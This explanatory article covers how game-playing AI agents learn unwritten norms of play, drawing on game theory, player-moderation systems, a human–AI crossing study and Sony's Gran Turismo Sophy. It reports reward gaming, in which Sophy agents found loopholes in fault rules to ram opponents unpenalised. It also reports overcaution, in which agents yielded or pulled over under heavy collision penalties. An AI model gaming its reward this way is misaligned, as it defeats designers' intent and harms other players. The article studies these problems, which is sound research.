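# Teaching game-playing AI the unwritten rules of play: etiquette, conventions and style learned from people

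## What the unwritten rules of play are, and how agents learn from people

An unwritten norm of play is an expectation that players hold each other to although the rules of the game do not state it. For example, footballers put the ball out of play when somebody needs treatment, and tennis partners in a friendly match do not argue over every close call. These norms matter to designers of game-playing AI when their systems play with people, because an agent (the AI system that plays) that learns only how to win learns little about how people expect it to play. Researchers have tried to teach agents these norms by writing them into the agent's goals, by training it on records of human games and by asking people which of two examples of play they prefer. The hardest question is whether training on people's preferences can capture a norm that nobody has written down.

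On the last lap of an online car race, one driver sits just behind another and has no clean way past before the finish. A light tap on the rival's rear bumper at the entry to the final corner would send that car wide. If the software records only who crosses the line first, and no steward (a human referee who decides who was at fault) is on duty, the program would allow the tap and the driver behind would win. People who race each other every week would still call it dirty, and a driver who made a habit of it would soon have trouble finding opponents.

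### Etiquette, conventions and play style

The driver holds back because of etiquette, an unwritten norm of restraint or courtesy that may reduce the chance of winning for a player who keeps it. Drivers may also follow conventions. A convention is one of several equally workable ways to coordinate, and it works because the others in the group use it too. On a narrow track, for example, drivers may expect a slow car to move left when the leader comes up to lap it, though moving right would work just as well if everybody knew to do it. Drivers also differ in play style, a recognisable way of playing among several that are allowed. One driver brakes early and waits for mistakes while another attacks at every corner, and nobody complains about either because drivers don't owe each other a particular style.

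These differences matter for a system that learns by trying to win. A convention helps whoever adopts it, so an agent that practises among people who move left will probably discover that moving left helps it win. Trying to win works against etiquette, because the better the agent becomes at finding ways to win, the more likely it is to find the tap. Winning often gives no guidance on style. If cautious and aggressive driving win equally often, the agent has no reason to settle on the style its designers had in mind. In the doctoral dissertation *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) makes a related complaint that the field has neglected style and concentrated on rational decision-making because results there are easy to measure.

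The line between conventions and etiquette is not sharp. Two players may each prefer a different signalling code and settle on one of them. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, notes that if one player later drops the agreed code, the partner who gave up a favourite loses twice and may well want to punish the lapse. The convention has then become partly a matter of etiquette.

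### What the theorists mean by an unwritten rule

In *Defining Rules* and the next chapter of their textbook *Rules of Play* (2003), Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman start from tic-tac-toe, whose printed rules fit into four sentences. They call these the operational rules. The game also has an underlying mathematical structure, which it shares with a game that looks quite different, in which two players take turns picking numbers from 1 to 9 and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. If the numbers are arranged in a magic square, the winning sets are the rows, columns and diagonals. The implicit rules are separate from both the operational rules and the mathematical structure, and cover etiquette, good sportsmanship and whatever else players take for granted.

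Their main example comes from an essay by Stephen Sniderman. A tic-tac-toe player sees that he can't stop his opponent from winning on the next turn. The rules set no time limit, so heDeclines to move and never loses. Sniderman observed that hardly anyone does this, and that anyone who did would seem childish and probably find that others no longer wanted to play with him.

Salen and Zimmerman think that no list of a game's implicit rules could be complete. Players may not tickle each other or hide the board, for example, and there are endless other rules like these. The rules also depend on who is playing. An adult may let a small child take back a foolish move at chess but refuse the same favour to a rival in a grudge match. Designers occasionally do write an implicit rule down, as in the booklet for the children's game Chutes and Ladders, which tells players to put the board where everyone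 can reach it. A designer can write down any particular norm once somebody has noticed the need for it, but there is little hope of noticing them all in advance.

Philosophers of sport have argued over whether such norms are part of a game. Formalists hold that the written rules alone define the game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Sport* (2020). Fred D'Agostino replied in "The Ethos of Games" (1981) that a game also has an ethos, a set of "unofficial, implicit conventions" that determine how its rules apply in an actual situation. For example, people playing football in a park often ignore the offside rule that professionals follow at a World Cup, but both groups are playing football. D'Agostino's term "conventions" covers both courtesy and coordination.

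The standard objection is that this view treats whatever a group does as what it ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a team whose members never pass to a black player. That could be a real convention, and the idea of an ethos gives no grounds for condemning it. William Morgan has answered that deep conventions, such as the amateur ideal of playing for the love of the game, give people a standard for judging the surface ones. But it isn't clear how people should judge the deep conventions themselves. The objection applies equally to machines. An agent that learned its norms faithfully from such a team would learn not to pass to that player, and the people who trained it would have to decide which norms it should keep.

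Norms may also be worth following even when they are not especially good in themselves. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that when players obey rules and implicit norms, they make a game a stable thing for people to attend to together. On that view, an agent that ignores the norms undermines this shared attention as well as spoiling the result.

### Norms as expectations

David Lewis published the classic analysis of conventions in 1969, and Bicchieri builds on it. Lewis treated a convention as one solution to a coordination game, a situation with several stable outcomes in which each person does best by matching the others. For example, everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right. Once a population has settled on either, nobody gains by switching alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Bicchieri uses the example of greetings. If everyone bows, a person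 who bows gets a payoff of 1 and a person who offers a hand gets 0, while the rest of the population hardly notices the difference.

Social norms in her sense begin with a conflict of interest. She uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gets the best result by defecting while the other cooperates. Both therefore defect and get their third-best outcome, when cooperating would have given both their second-best. Two drivers who trade taps all afternoon are in a similar position, since each would like to be the only one who does it, but both would be better off if neither did. A norm of cooperation changes the payoffs. Defecting against a cooperator drops from the best result to the third-best because other people punish it, so neither player has a reason to abandon mutual cooperation. Mutual defection also remains stable, so the norm survives only while people expect it to.

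The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes two kinds of expectation in Bicchieri's theory: empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what other people will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what other people think one ought to do. People who follow a norm prefer to conform provided they hold both. A driver leaves room at the corner because she believes that the other drivers do and that they would think badly of her if she did not. To choose the side on which to let the leader past, she only needs to know what the others do.

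So nobody can identify a norm just by watching what people do. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever their neighbours did, so the habit is not a norm. A norm can also be hard to observe. The same encyclopedia article cites Colin Turnbull's 1972 report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share. Their norm of sharing was strong enough to shape how they hunted, yet an observer who counted shared meals would have found little sign of it. Recorded games are imperfect evidence of norms for the same two reasons. Common moves may be mere habit, and a norm may show only in situations that players try to avoid.

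### Occasions

Learning or testing a norm requires occasions, which are moments in a game when the norm applies and a player could break it. For example, we can't tell whether a driver follows the norm against ramming if no other cars are on the track. Bicchieri describes how people learn norms similarly. Through repeated encounters, they come to see certain situations as typical cases for a norm, and they then follow it by default in similar cases until the disadvantages of doing so become too obvious to ignore.

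Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, formally define a similar concept, the "sanctioning opportunity", as a moment when one player can punish another. In their example, a driver can honk or not honk whenever another driver is within earshot, and a honk counts as disapproval and silence as approval. A sanctioning opportunity is a choice for the person who might object, while an occasion is a choice for the player who might misbehave. In both cases, somebody has to count the moments when nothing happened, because otherwise the data won't record good conduct.

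Whether an agent appears well-mannered can depend on whether its fouls are counted per race or per opportunity. Suppose an agent drives 500 races, meets a corner where tapping another car would help it in only four of them, and taps one once. That is one foul in 500 races, which looks like excellent manners, but it is also one foul in the four races where the agent had something to gain.

### Policies, rewards and loopholes

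An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the situation, such as the speeds and positions of nearby cars, and assigns a probability to each available action. Vinitsky and colleagues describe the standard mathematical framework for games with several players. The game is in some state, and each player observes part of it. Every player picks an action. The state then changes, partly by chance, and each player receives a number called the reward.

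Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent plays, at first very badly, and the training procedure adjusts its policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Because the goal is to maximize total reward over time, an agent can learn to give up a place now to win later. In self-play, the agent trains with or against copies of itself. Designers like self-play because it supplies any amount of practice against opponents of suitable strength without human players. But it is weak at teaching norms because no people are involved. Copies of an agent may settle on moving right to let the leader past, and playing more games with each other won't teach them that people move left.

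Etiquette fares even worse, as a simple example shows. In a race where a win gives a reward of 1 and anything else gives 0, the tap at the last corner might raise the chance of winning from 30 to 60 per cent. The average reward is then 0.6 for tapping and 0.3 for clean driving, so training will make the tap more likely. The designer can subtract a penalty for contact, as the makers of Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing agent, did. In this example, any penalty above 0.3 gives clean driving the higher average reward. But at a corner where the tap raises the chance of winning from 10 to 90 per cent, tapping still gives the higher reward after a penalty of 0.4. A human driver with decent manners does not weigh the norm against the chance of winning in this way, or at least not so readily.

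Agents can also exploit loopholes in a reward, earning it in ways that defeat the designer's purpose. Suppose a designer deducts one point from a tic-tac-toe agent for each loss but sets no time limit. The agent could then avoid every deduction by never moving, like Sniderman's staller.

Human players exploit loopholes too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example that the philosopher John Russell took from an 1887 baseball game between Louisville and Brooklyn. After scoring, Reddy Mack of Louisville obstructed the Brooklyn catcher so that a teammate could score behind him. The rules forbade interference by base runners, but Mack was no longer a base runner once he had crossed home plate. The umpire still called the teammate out, and the authorities later changed the rule to match. Russell concludes that officials have to interpret rules in light of what the sport is meant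 to test, which a program that adds up reward does not understand.

### Learning from records and from judgments

Nobody can write down every norm, so designers have looked for ways to learn norms directly from people. The simplest is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict what human players did in recorded games. Each training example pairs a situation with the action a person took in it, and training raises the probability the policy gives to that action, whether or not it helped the person win. If the recorded drivers leave room at corners, the policy will mostly leave room too, and a chess policy can learn to resign lost games if the records include resignations.

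However, cloning copies whatever is in the records, which don't label whether a move reflects a rule, a strategy, a habit or a blunder. Salen and Zimmerman stress the difference between a rule and good strategy, such as blocking an opponent who has two marks in a row in tic-tac-toe, but the two look alike in a log of moves. Norms that rarely apply leave few examples to copy. Small errors can also lead the agent into positions that no recorded player reached, where it has nothing to imitate.

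Preference comparisons rely less on records of play and more on a human judge, who watches two short pieces of play and decides which is better. The method looks promising for norms that nobody has put into words, because the judge does not have to name the norm that makes one piece worse. Designers use many of these judgments to train a reward model, a network that scores any piece of play, and then use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

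To get from verdicts to scores, designers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two pieces of play, and exp is the exponential function. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a judge prefers A is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 3 for A gives about 0.95. Because the probability depends only on the difference, scores of 102 and 101 also give about 0.73, and a single score has no meaning on its own.

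In training, the verdicts are known and the scores are not, so the procedure adjusts the network to make the verdicts people gave as probable as possible. If the model gives A a probability of 0.73 and the judge chooses A, the correction is small. If the judge chooses B, which had a probability of only 0.27, the correction is nearly three times as large and pushes the two scores towards each other.

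The formula can give the same difference in score for a firm norm with a dissenting minority as for a mild preference that everyone shares. Suppose 73 of 100 judges consistently prefer a clean pass to a tap and the other 27 consistently prefer the tap. The best-fitting difference is again about 1, the same as if all 100 leaned slightly towards the clean pass and wavered from one viewing to the next.

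A reward model can learn about a norm from a comparison of two clips only if at least one of them shows a situation where the norm applies. From two clips of driving on an empty straight, the model may learn which racing line people admire, but nothing about contact between cars. Loopholes can also return, because reinforcement learning may find play that the reward model scores highly but that no judge would have approved.

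Bicchieri's account of norms raises a further difficulty. A judge who says which clip is better reports a personal opinion, whereas conformity to a norm depends on what people believe others expect, and the two can differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple, yet the same landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Players may be just as wrong about each other, so asking judges which pass they like better could produce a different reward model from asking them which pass other drivers would accept, even if the clips are the same.

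## Finding out which norms players hold

A team cannot ask judges about a norm it has not noticed. If the designers of a racing game have never heard drivers complain about some trick, none of their questions or pairs of clips will cover it. It makes sense to start with methods that can reveal norms nobody on the team expected, before measuring how firmly players hold the norms the team already knows.

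### Watching people play

The folklorist Linda Hughes studied girls at an American elementary school who played foursquare at break. Four players each stand in one of four squares and bounce a ball into each other's squares. Whoever misses goes to the back of the queue, the others move up, and the player in the top square serves and calls the rules for the round. A favourite call was "Rooie rules", after a girl named Rooie. In "Beyond the Rules of the Game: Why Are Rooie Rules Nice?" (1983), Hughes reports that players found it easier to say that these rules were nice than to list them.

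The girls used "nice" and "mean" to describe how they ought to treat each other under any set of rules the server called. A hard bounce that put somebody out might be mean, yet the girls could accept it if it made room for a friend waiting in the queue. Nobody could explain the difference from a log of bounces unless it also recorded who was friends with whom. *Game Playing*, a 2009 article in the *American Journal of Play*, similarly gives players' social identities an important role in children's rule-based games.

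For an online game, fieldwork of this kind means playing for some months, reading the chat and the forums, and noting what happened just before each complaint. This gives the team a list of candidate norms, the words players use for them and when they apply. It doesn't show how many players agree, because the people observed may all belong to one group, as Hughes's girls all went to one school. Fieldwork also works badly for norms that almost everybody keeps, because an observer may wait a long time to see anyone break one.

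### Breaking a norm to see what happens

The sociologist Harold Garfinkel had his students break the rules of a game on purpose. For *A Conception of, and Experiments with, "Trust" as a Condition of Stable Concerted Actions* (1963), 67 students played noughts and crosses with 253 people, the youngest five years old. The student let the other person go first, then rubbed out that person's mark, moved it to another square and made their own mark, as if this were normal.

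All but 13 of the 253 people reacted to the oddness of the move. About half asked for or demanded an explanation, and another quarter accused the student of something or criticised the move. How upset they became depended on what they thought was going on. Half of the 103 people who took it for cheating at ordinary noughts and crosses were strongly disturbed, compared with only one of the 30 who decided that the student was playing a new game. If an AI player is used to break norms, people may likewise conclude that it is playing a different game, and their mild reaction would then make the norm look weaker than it is.

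The experiment has an obvious weakness as evidence about unwritten norms, because moving an opponent's mark breaks the written rules. The students also reported on people they had provoked themselves, and no comparison group played a normal game. Garfinkel's smaller trial with chess comes closer to testing an unwritten norm. Before making his move, he would swap identical pieces, which left the position unchanged. His opponents tried to stop him, told him he was spoiling the game and made him promise not to do it in the next one. When he asked which rule he had broken, they couldn't name one or explain, even to their own satisfaction, what was wrong. An interviewer who asked chess players to list their norms would surely never have heard of this one.

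A breach that nobody protests is weaker evidence of which norms players hold than one that draws a protest. Jarske (2016), in *Social Beings and Social Actions*, a thesis on Garfinkel's article, recalls a card game among friends in which Jarske had misunderstood a rule. The game reached a dead end, but the group kept taking turns because everybody assumed the others were playing correctly.

The best-known breach in an online game lasted much longer. David Myers, a media professor at Loyola University, played a hero named Twixt in City of Heroes, where heroes and villains could fight each other in certain zones. According to the blog The Alexandrian, he used any tactic the rules allowed to win in these zones. Other players considered some of these tactics unfair. He also disrupted the friendly chat between heroes and villains and got in the way of players collecting rewards there. Kotaku reports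 that the response began with gentle warnings and grew into threats against him and his family. According to The Escapist, some players tried to find and publish his real name and address.

The gentle warnings may be the most useful part for a designer, since people give them to somebody they assume doesn't know the norm yet. The affair also led players to put the norm into words. One tactic was to teleport an enemy next to computer-controlled guards, who killed them. In the forum thread *'Twixt'?*, a commenter stated the etiquette fairly exactly and gave the reason for it, calling the tactic "technically within the 'rules'" but unsporting because it involves no fight and no skill.

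It is much harder to tell which breach the players were punishing. In *Myers (Twixt) Behavioral CoX Study*, a reply to players on the game's forum, Myers denies that the teleporting was typical of his play and says his critics distorted it. The Broken Toys blog post *Transgressive Behavior* lists several of Twixt's chat lines, including "hoho" and jeers at opponents who came back for revenge. Players may have objected to the tactic, the jeering, or a stranger who ignored the warnings. A cleaner trial would have changed one of these at a time, for instance by having a polite or silent character use the same tactic.

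Myers also had a view to defend. In *Play Redux is Solo-Play*, a review of Myers's later book, Wirman describes his concern that the social norms of multiplayer games threaten the naturally selfish character of play. The other players never agreed to take part. A studio could avoid most of these problems by running small breaches on a test server with volunteers who know that some players will behave oddly.

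### Paying people to guess the common answer

Once a team has a list of suspected norms, it can ask many players about each. On an ordinary questionnaire, players give their personal opinions and may choose whichever answer makes them look good. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber devised an alternative in "Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games" (2013). They described a situation and had participants rate each possible action on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. Participants earned a bonus if their rating matched the one most others in the session chose.

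The bonus rewards players for matching other people's answers. If a player sees nothing wrong with an action but expects most people to call it very inappropriate, she earns more by giving their answer than her own. The ratings therefore measure what people believe the shared judgment to be, which is close to what Bicchieri calls a normative expectation.

Krupka and Weber used their method to study sharing. In one version of their game, a person has $10 and may give some of it to a stranger. In the other, both people have $5, and the first person may give money to the other or take it. The possible final divisions are the same, but raters thought it worse to end up with everything by taking it than by failing to give. Players were also more generous in the second version. So the ratings captured an influence on behaviour that the payoffs alone would not have predicted.

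Suppose a team asks 100 players about finishing off an opponent whose connection has dropped. Of these, 48 choose very inappropriate (−1), 30 somewhat inappropriate (−1/3), 15 somewhat appropriate (+1/3) and 7 very appropriate (+1). The mean is

(48 × (−1) + 30 × (−1/3) + 15 × (1/3) + 7 × 1) / 100 = −0.46

The 48 who chose the most common rating get the bonus. Of the 100, 78 rated the action as inappropriate to some degree, so there seems to be a norm against it.

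The result applies only to the situation described. Players might feel differently if the opponent was about to win, if a tournament place depended on the match, or if the opponent had disconnected out of spite. Researchers need a separate question for each variant, changing one detail at a time, and they need the fieldwork to tell which details to change. The bonus also pays people to hide unusual opinions. Asking for personal opinions separately, without a bonus, avoids this problem. If most players privately accept the action but expect others to condemn it, the norm may not last once they find out they have misjudged each other.

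### Letting players judge real cases

A written description leaves out most of what happens in a match. Two game companies had players judge real matches. The companies wanted moderators, but the verdicts also record what players will and won't tolerate.

Riot Games opened the Tribunal in 2011 for League of Legends, a game between two teams of five. Players could report each other after a match, and the system grouped the reports about each player into a case. Volunteers read the chat and match statistics, then voted to punish or pardon the player. Jeremy Blackburn and Haewoon Kwak trained a classifier to predict these verdicts. Their paper "STFU NOOB!" (2014) used more than 10 million reports about 1.46 million players. The classifier predicted verdicts well where the volunteers had agreed overwhelmingly, and it kept much of its accuracy when they trained it on cases from one region and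 tested it on cases from another.

This shows that a program can learn the clear part of a community's judgment from examples, without anyone defining bad behaviour for it. But designers need the least help with clear cases. The records also don't show how often people behave well on the same occasions, since only reported players came before the Tribunal. Volunteers who voted to punish a player did so for a whole case, which might contain insults, deliberate losing and an early exit, without indicating which of these was decisive. Riot had also published a code of conduct, so many of the offences broke written rules. For a time, Riot rewarded volunteers for voting with the majority, which gave them the same reason as Krupka and Weber's participants to guess what others would say.

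In 2013, Valve started Overwatch, a player-review system for its shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. Experienced players watched several rounds of a replay that followed one suspect, with names and chat hidden, and decided whether the evidence proved each charge beyond reasonable doubt. Most charges concerned cheating software, which the written rules already forbid. The exception was griefing, which means deliberately spoiling the game for others, often one's own team.

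Valve gave more weight to reviewers with a good record. That makes sense for cheating, because a suspect either ran the software or didn't. It is more doubtful for griefing, where the only standard for the right answer is what players accept, so a reviewer with a minority view would look inaccurate. The lack of chat in replays also matters more for griefing, because a replay looks the same whether a player who blocks a doorway is tormenting a teammate or carrying out a joke they had agreed on.

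A team collecting such verdicts to train an agent would do better to sample moments at random from ordinary matches, so that judges also see players follow the norm. It should ask judges about one action at a time and show them both the play and the chat. Some developers leave the judging to stewards or in-house testers, who are easier to instruct than a crowd but bring the habits of a much smaller group.

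### Comparing encounters that went well with those that went badly

Some norms are so automatic that players may not put them into words, even to complain when someone breaks them. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, tried to recover such norms from movement alone. They built a game in which one person controls a pedestrian and another a car, both heading for the same crossing point. Each moves along a fixed line and can only speed up, slow down or hold speed. A trial lasts about six seconds.

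Both players start with 50 points and lose some for as long as they accelerate or brake. The first one across gets another 50. A collision resets both scores to zero, then the car's player loses 100 points and the pedestrian's player loses 150. The pair does best when one holds a steady speed and the other goes through first. The researchers had 96 adults play in groups of three. In each trial, two of them played each other while the third played against a simple program, and nobody knew who their partner was. The researchers ranked the resulting 3,456 encounters between people by the two players' combined score, with collisions in a separate category. They then compared the top of the ranking with the bottom and drew three principles from the differences.

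They call the first principle outcome predictability: both players can tell early on how the encounter will end. To measure it, they trained a network to look at the last second of movement and estimate the probability *p* of each of three outcomes (pedestrian first, car first or collision). They then calculated the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

h = −Σ p log₂ p

If all three outcomes are equally likely, the entropy h is about 1.58 bits. If one is 90 per cent likely and the others 5 per cent each, h falls to about 0.57. Entropy dropped quickly in the best encounters, but in trials with a collision it stayed high until late.

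Value alignment means that one player claims priority while the other gives way. The researchers gave each player an angle at every moment, from 0 degrees for pure self-interest to 90 for pure altruism:

θ = arctan(r_other / r_self)

Here r_self rises with the player's own current speed and average speed so far, and r_other rises with the other player's average speed so far. The players' attitudes are supposed to complement each other when the two angles add up to about 90 degrees. A lower sum means both are racing, and a higher sum means both are hanging back. The sum settled near 90 quickly in the best encounters and stayed below it before collisions.

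The formula is a weaker measure of attitudes than its name suggests. If the scaling that adjusts for the car's higher speed applies to each player's own movement, the two average speeds cancel out, leaving the players' current speeds. The sum is then exactly 90 degrees when these balance out around the human average. On that reading, a low sum before a collision shows that the pair was going fast, and the researchers are interpreting that speed as selfishness.

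Advantage awareness has no single score, so the researchers compared who crossed first from different starting positions and speeds. A player who started closer or faster was more likely to go first. When the start was even, the car tended to go first, which Yang and colleagues link to its smaller penalty for a collision.

This last finding illustrates a danger of the method. On many real streets, people expect drivers to give way to pedestrians. In the game, the pedestrian gave way more often, very likely because the designers had penalized the pedestrian more heavily for a collision. The researchers then advised that their AI agents should be somewhat more assertive as the car and more careful as the pedestrian. That may be good advice for scoring points, but nobody had asked the players whether they thought the car was entitled to go first.

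To find out whether the principles help an agent, Yang and colleagues first tested five small, fast language models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4-Mini. A model took over from a human player at one of 6,924 decision points and acted for two seconds while the other player's recorded movement continued. With only a neutral description of the task, three of the models had a higher estimated risk of collision than people and were no more likely to cross first. GPT-5.4-Mini was safer than people but gave way too much. Asking the models to work out the other player's intentions did not significantly help, and telling them to avoid risk made them overcautious. When the prompt contained the three principles, three models had a lower risk of collision than people and still crossed first about as often.

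The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy DeepSeek's decisions under each kind of prompt. They then had 24 new people play against these networks without knowing they were playing AI. Pairs that included the agent with the three principles scored nearly four times as much on average as pairs with the neutrally prompted agent, and 43 per cent more than pairs of people had scored in the original experiment. The human partners in these pairs averaged 68 points, their best result against any of the agents.

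The 43 per cent is less impressive next to the result for the agent that was told only to avoid risk. The norm-prompted agent's pairs beat that agent's pairs by only 12 per cent, so the cautious agent's pairs must have beaten the human pairs by about 28 per cent. Much of the gain over human play seems to come from avoiding damaging collisions, which takes no knowledge of norms. The principles also help, since they let the agent go first when that is reasonable, but their effect is smaller than the full 43 per cent.

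Yang and colleagues also trained agents to imitate the recorded players. None of these imitators matched the norm-prompted agent when the agents played each other. The one trained only on the best encounters did worse than those trained on a wider range, apparently because it had never seen anyone recover from a bad start. The researchers conclude that imitation cannot recover the logic of human coordination. That seems too strong a conclusion from small networks and one game, but the results do show that training only on successful encounters can make an imitator worse.

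The game leaves out much of what makes etiquette matter. Partners are anonymous and cannot speak, apologise or refuse to play again, so nobody has a reputation to lose. The method also defines a good encounter as one with a high combined score. It can find conventions that help both players, but it would miss a courtesy that lowers the pair's score, and might even count it as a mistake. The researchers did not report asking the 24 people whether the agent had seemed considerate, though this would have been easy to do.

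### Whose norms count

Averages can hide a disagreement. In the invented survey about the disconnected opponent, suppose that half of the 100 players came from ranked matches and half from casual ones, and that they answered like this:

| Players | Very inappropriate | Somewhat inappropriate | Somewhat appropriate | Very appropriate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.87 |
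| Casual | 8 | 20 | 15 | 7 | −0.05 |
| All | 48 | 30 | 15 | 7 | −0.46 |

The ranked players have a firm norm and the casual players hardly have one at all. The overall mean describes neither group, and nor would a reward model trained on the pooled answers. One measure of the split is the share of the total variance in the ratings that comes from the difference between the two group means. That share is about 43 per cent here, which is a good reason to treat the groups separately. If it were close to zero, players would still disagree, but knowing which kind of match they play would not help to predict their answers.

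A team can repeat this calculation for each region, skill level and community. Casual players who earn a bonus for matching "other players" may not know whether that includes ranked players, so it is better to name the group whose answers they should predict. The team can then ask each group to predict the other's ratings, which shows whether the two know that they differ. This could help an agent that plays with mixed groups, where one person may take offense at something another considers part of the game.

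Blackburn and Kwak's regional trial suggests another check, which is to train a classifier on verdicts from one region and test it on verdicts from a second. If it does badly, the two regions probably judge differently. Good results are weaker evidence of agreement, since easy cases can make up most of the score. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of age or gender on their participants' scores, but groups with equal scores can still expect different behaviour and find each other rude.

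Communities may matter more than regions. In the zone where Twixt played, some people wanted to fight, some wanted to talk and some wanted to collect rewards, and surveys of each group would have given different accounts of what he did wrong. The sample also needs enough people from small communities. With ratings as spread out as those in the invented survey, the margin of error is about ±0.12 for 100 players. For ten players it is about ±0.39, which is too wide on a scale from −1 to +1 to tell a firm norm from a mild one.

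Each method also leaves people out. Forums attract players with strong opinions. Overwatch admitted only experienced players, though newcomers are most likely to suffer when veterans are harsh. Children and people who don't speak the survey's language are often missed too. Players who have quit are probably the hardest to reach. Some of them left because of how a community treated them and may be the best people to explain what is wrong with its norms, but a sample of current players excludes them. A studio that still has their e-mail addresses could survey them by e-mail.

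## Writing etiquette and style into the reward by hand

A team that knows which norms players hold can write them into the reward as penalties and bonuses. A method that learns norms from people is worth the trouble only if it does better than a hand-written reward. The best-documented hand-written reward is that of Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent that Sony's research division built for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agent came to beat some of the world's best players under sportsmanship rules that are important but imprecise.

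Sophy learned by trial and error and did not imitate human players, unlike the Drivatars in the rival Forza series. Ten times a second it received the positions, speeds and accelerations of its own car and the cars nearby, then chose how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. The basic reward favoured progress around the track and penalised going off course, hitting a wall or losing traction. Within a day or two, agents trained this way were faster than 95 per cent of the human players in the team's reference data.

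Speed was not enough to win races. If the car in front was fast, the agent learned to follow it, because following earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on nearby opponents and an equal penalty for losing it. This encouraged the agent to overtake, but also to push other cars out of the way.

### A penalty for every collision

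Stewards in Gran Turismo events can penalise a driver for contact, and the game then forces the car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. They tolerate small accidental touches and consider the context, such as how the contact affected the cars immediately afterwards. The game's contact signal showed only that Sophy's car had touched another, so the team began with the simplest rule, subtracting reward for every collision, whoever caused it.

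Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes the result in tests against skilled drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes the game. The agent was sometimes too cautious. It braked around opponents and gave way when they approached, which human racers could have learned to exploit. To show the effect more clearly, the team trained another agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, then drove on alone.

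For example, suppose that holding its line beside a rival is worth 0.1 points to an agent, and that the rival hits it 4 per cent of the time. If the penalty for each collision is 1 point, the expected penalty is 0.04 points and the agent does better to hold its line. If the penalty is more than 2.5 points, the agent does better to give way, even though the collisions are not its fault.

### Trying to assign blame

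The team then looked for ways to penalise only the collisions that Sophy caused. One idea was to train a classifier on collisions where people had identified the car at fault, much as Blackburn and Kwak did with the verdicts of League of Legends players. But the Sophy team had too few labelled collisions. In Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from.

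The team instead wrote rules for assigning fault by hand, using the data it had and conversations with stewards. It tried several versions, but according to Sony AI, the agent found loopholes in all of them that let it hit an opponent without a penalty. Wurman and colleagues also report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

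A designer can check a fault rule only against collisions that have already happened, but training changes which collisions happen. Suppose a rule correctly assigns fault in 95 of 100 recorded collisions, and the five it misses are all light taps at the entry to a corner. An agent trained with that rule loses reward for other kinds of contact but can gain places by tapping without a penalty. It will learn to tap, and the rule will soon be wrong about most of the agent's collisions.

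Just over a week before Sophy's first event against top players, in July 2021, the team tried its latest agents against some of the best racers at Polyphony Digital. The agents rammed opponents aside and aggressively blocked anyone who tried to pass. The team was told that the agents would be thrown out of the real event for poor sportsmanship. People who knew the norm could recognise a breach on sight, even though months of work had not produced a formula for it.

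### Three penalties added together

In the week that remained, the team changed the reward so that it no longer depended on correctly judging who was at fault, and instead added together three penalties. The any-collision penalty was small and applied to every contact, regardless of fault. The rear-end penalty rose with the square of the difference in speed between Sophy's car and the car it ran into. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, where the cars could exceed 300 km/h, an unsporting-collision penalty also applied to contact that Sophy had probably caused: rear-ending an opponent, sideswiping one on a straight or colliding in the middle of a turn.

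If *v* is the difference in speed and *k* a constant that the designers choose, the rear-end penalty is

penalty = k × v²

The penalty is 4k at 2 metres per second and 100k at 10 metres per second, so an impact five times as fast brings a penalty 25 times as large. A light nudge therefore brings only a small penalty, which fits the stewards' tolerance of small accidental contact, while a hard shunt is rarely worth the place it gains.

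The small penalty for any contact closed the loopholes, because the agent now lost reward whenever it hit anybody. The other two penalties let the team punish clear misconduct more heavily without raising the general penalty to the level that had made the agent timid.

Wurman and colleagues tested this by removing the any-collision penalty from the reward, and then all the collision penalties. They raced teams of four of these agents against four copies of the finished Sophy and counted "questionable collisions", a rough measure of contact that might earn a penalty. Both changes made the agents notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards also judged these agents much too unsportsmanlike. Their judgment is stronger evidence than the count, which is a hand-made approximation of it.

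### The two events of 2021

Four copies of Sophy raced four top players on three tracks in July, and again in October. The winner of each race scored 10 points and the last car 1, with double points at Sarthe. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) gives the totals and enough of the finishing positions to work out the rest:

| | Sophy, July | Humans, July | Sophy, October | Humans, October |
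|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside and Maggiore | 40 | 38 | 54 | 24 |
| Sarthe | 30 | 48 | 50 | 28 |
| Total | 70 | 86 | 104 | 52 |

In July the four agents received two collision infractions and one warning, and the four humans received one infraction. That is a large improvement on agents that testers had wanted to disqualify a week earlier. The numbers are too small to show whether Sophy's etiquette was worse than the humans' or nearly as good, and they don't account for how often each driver had something to gain from contact.

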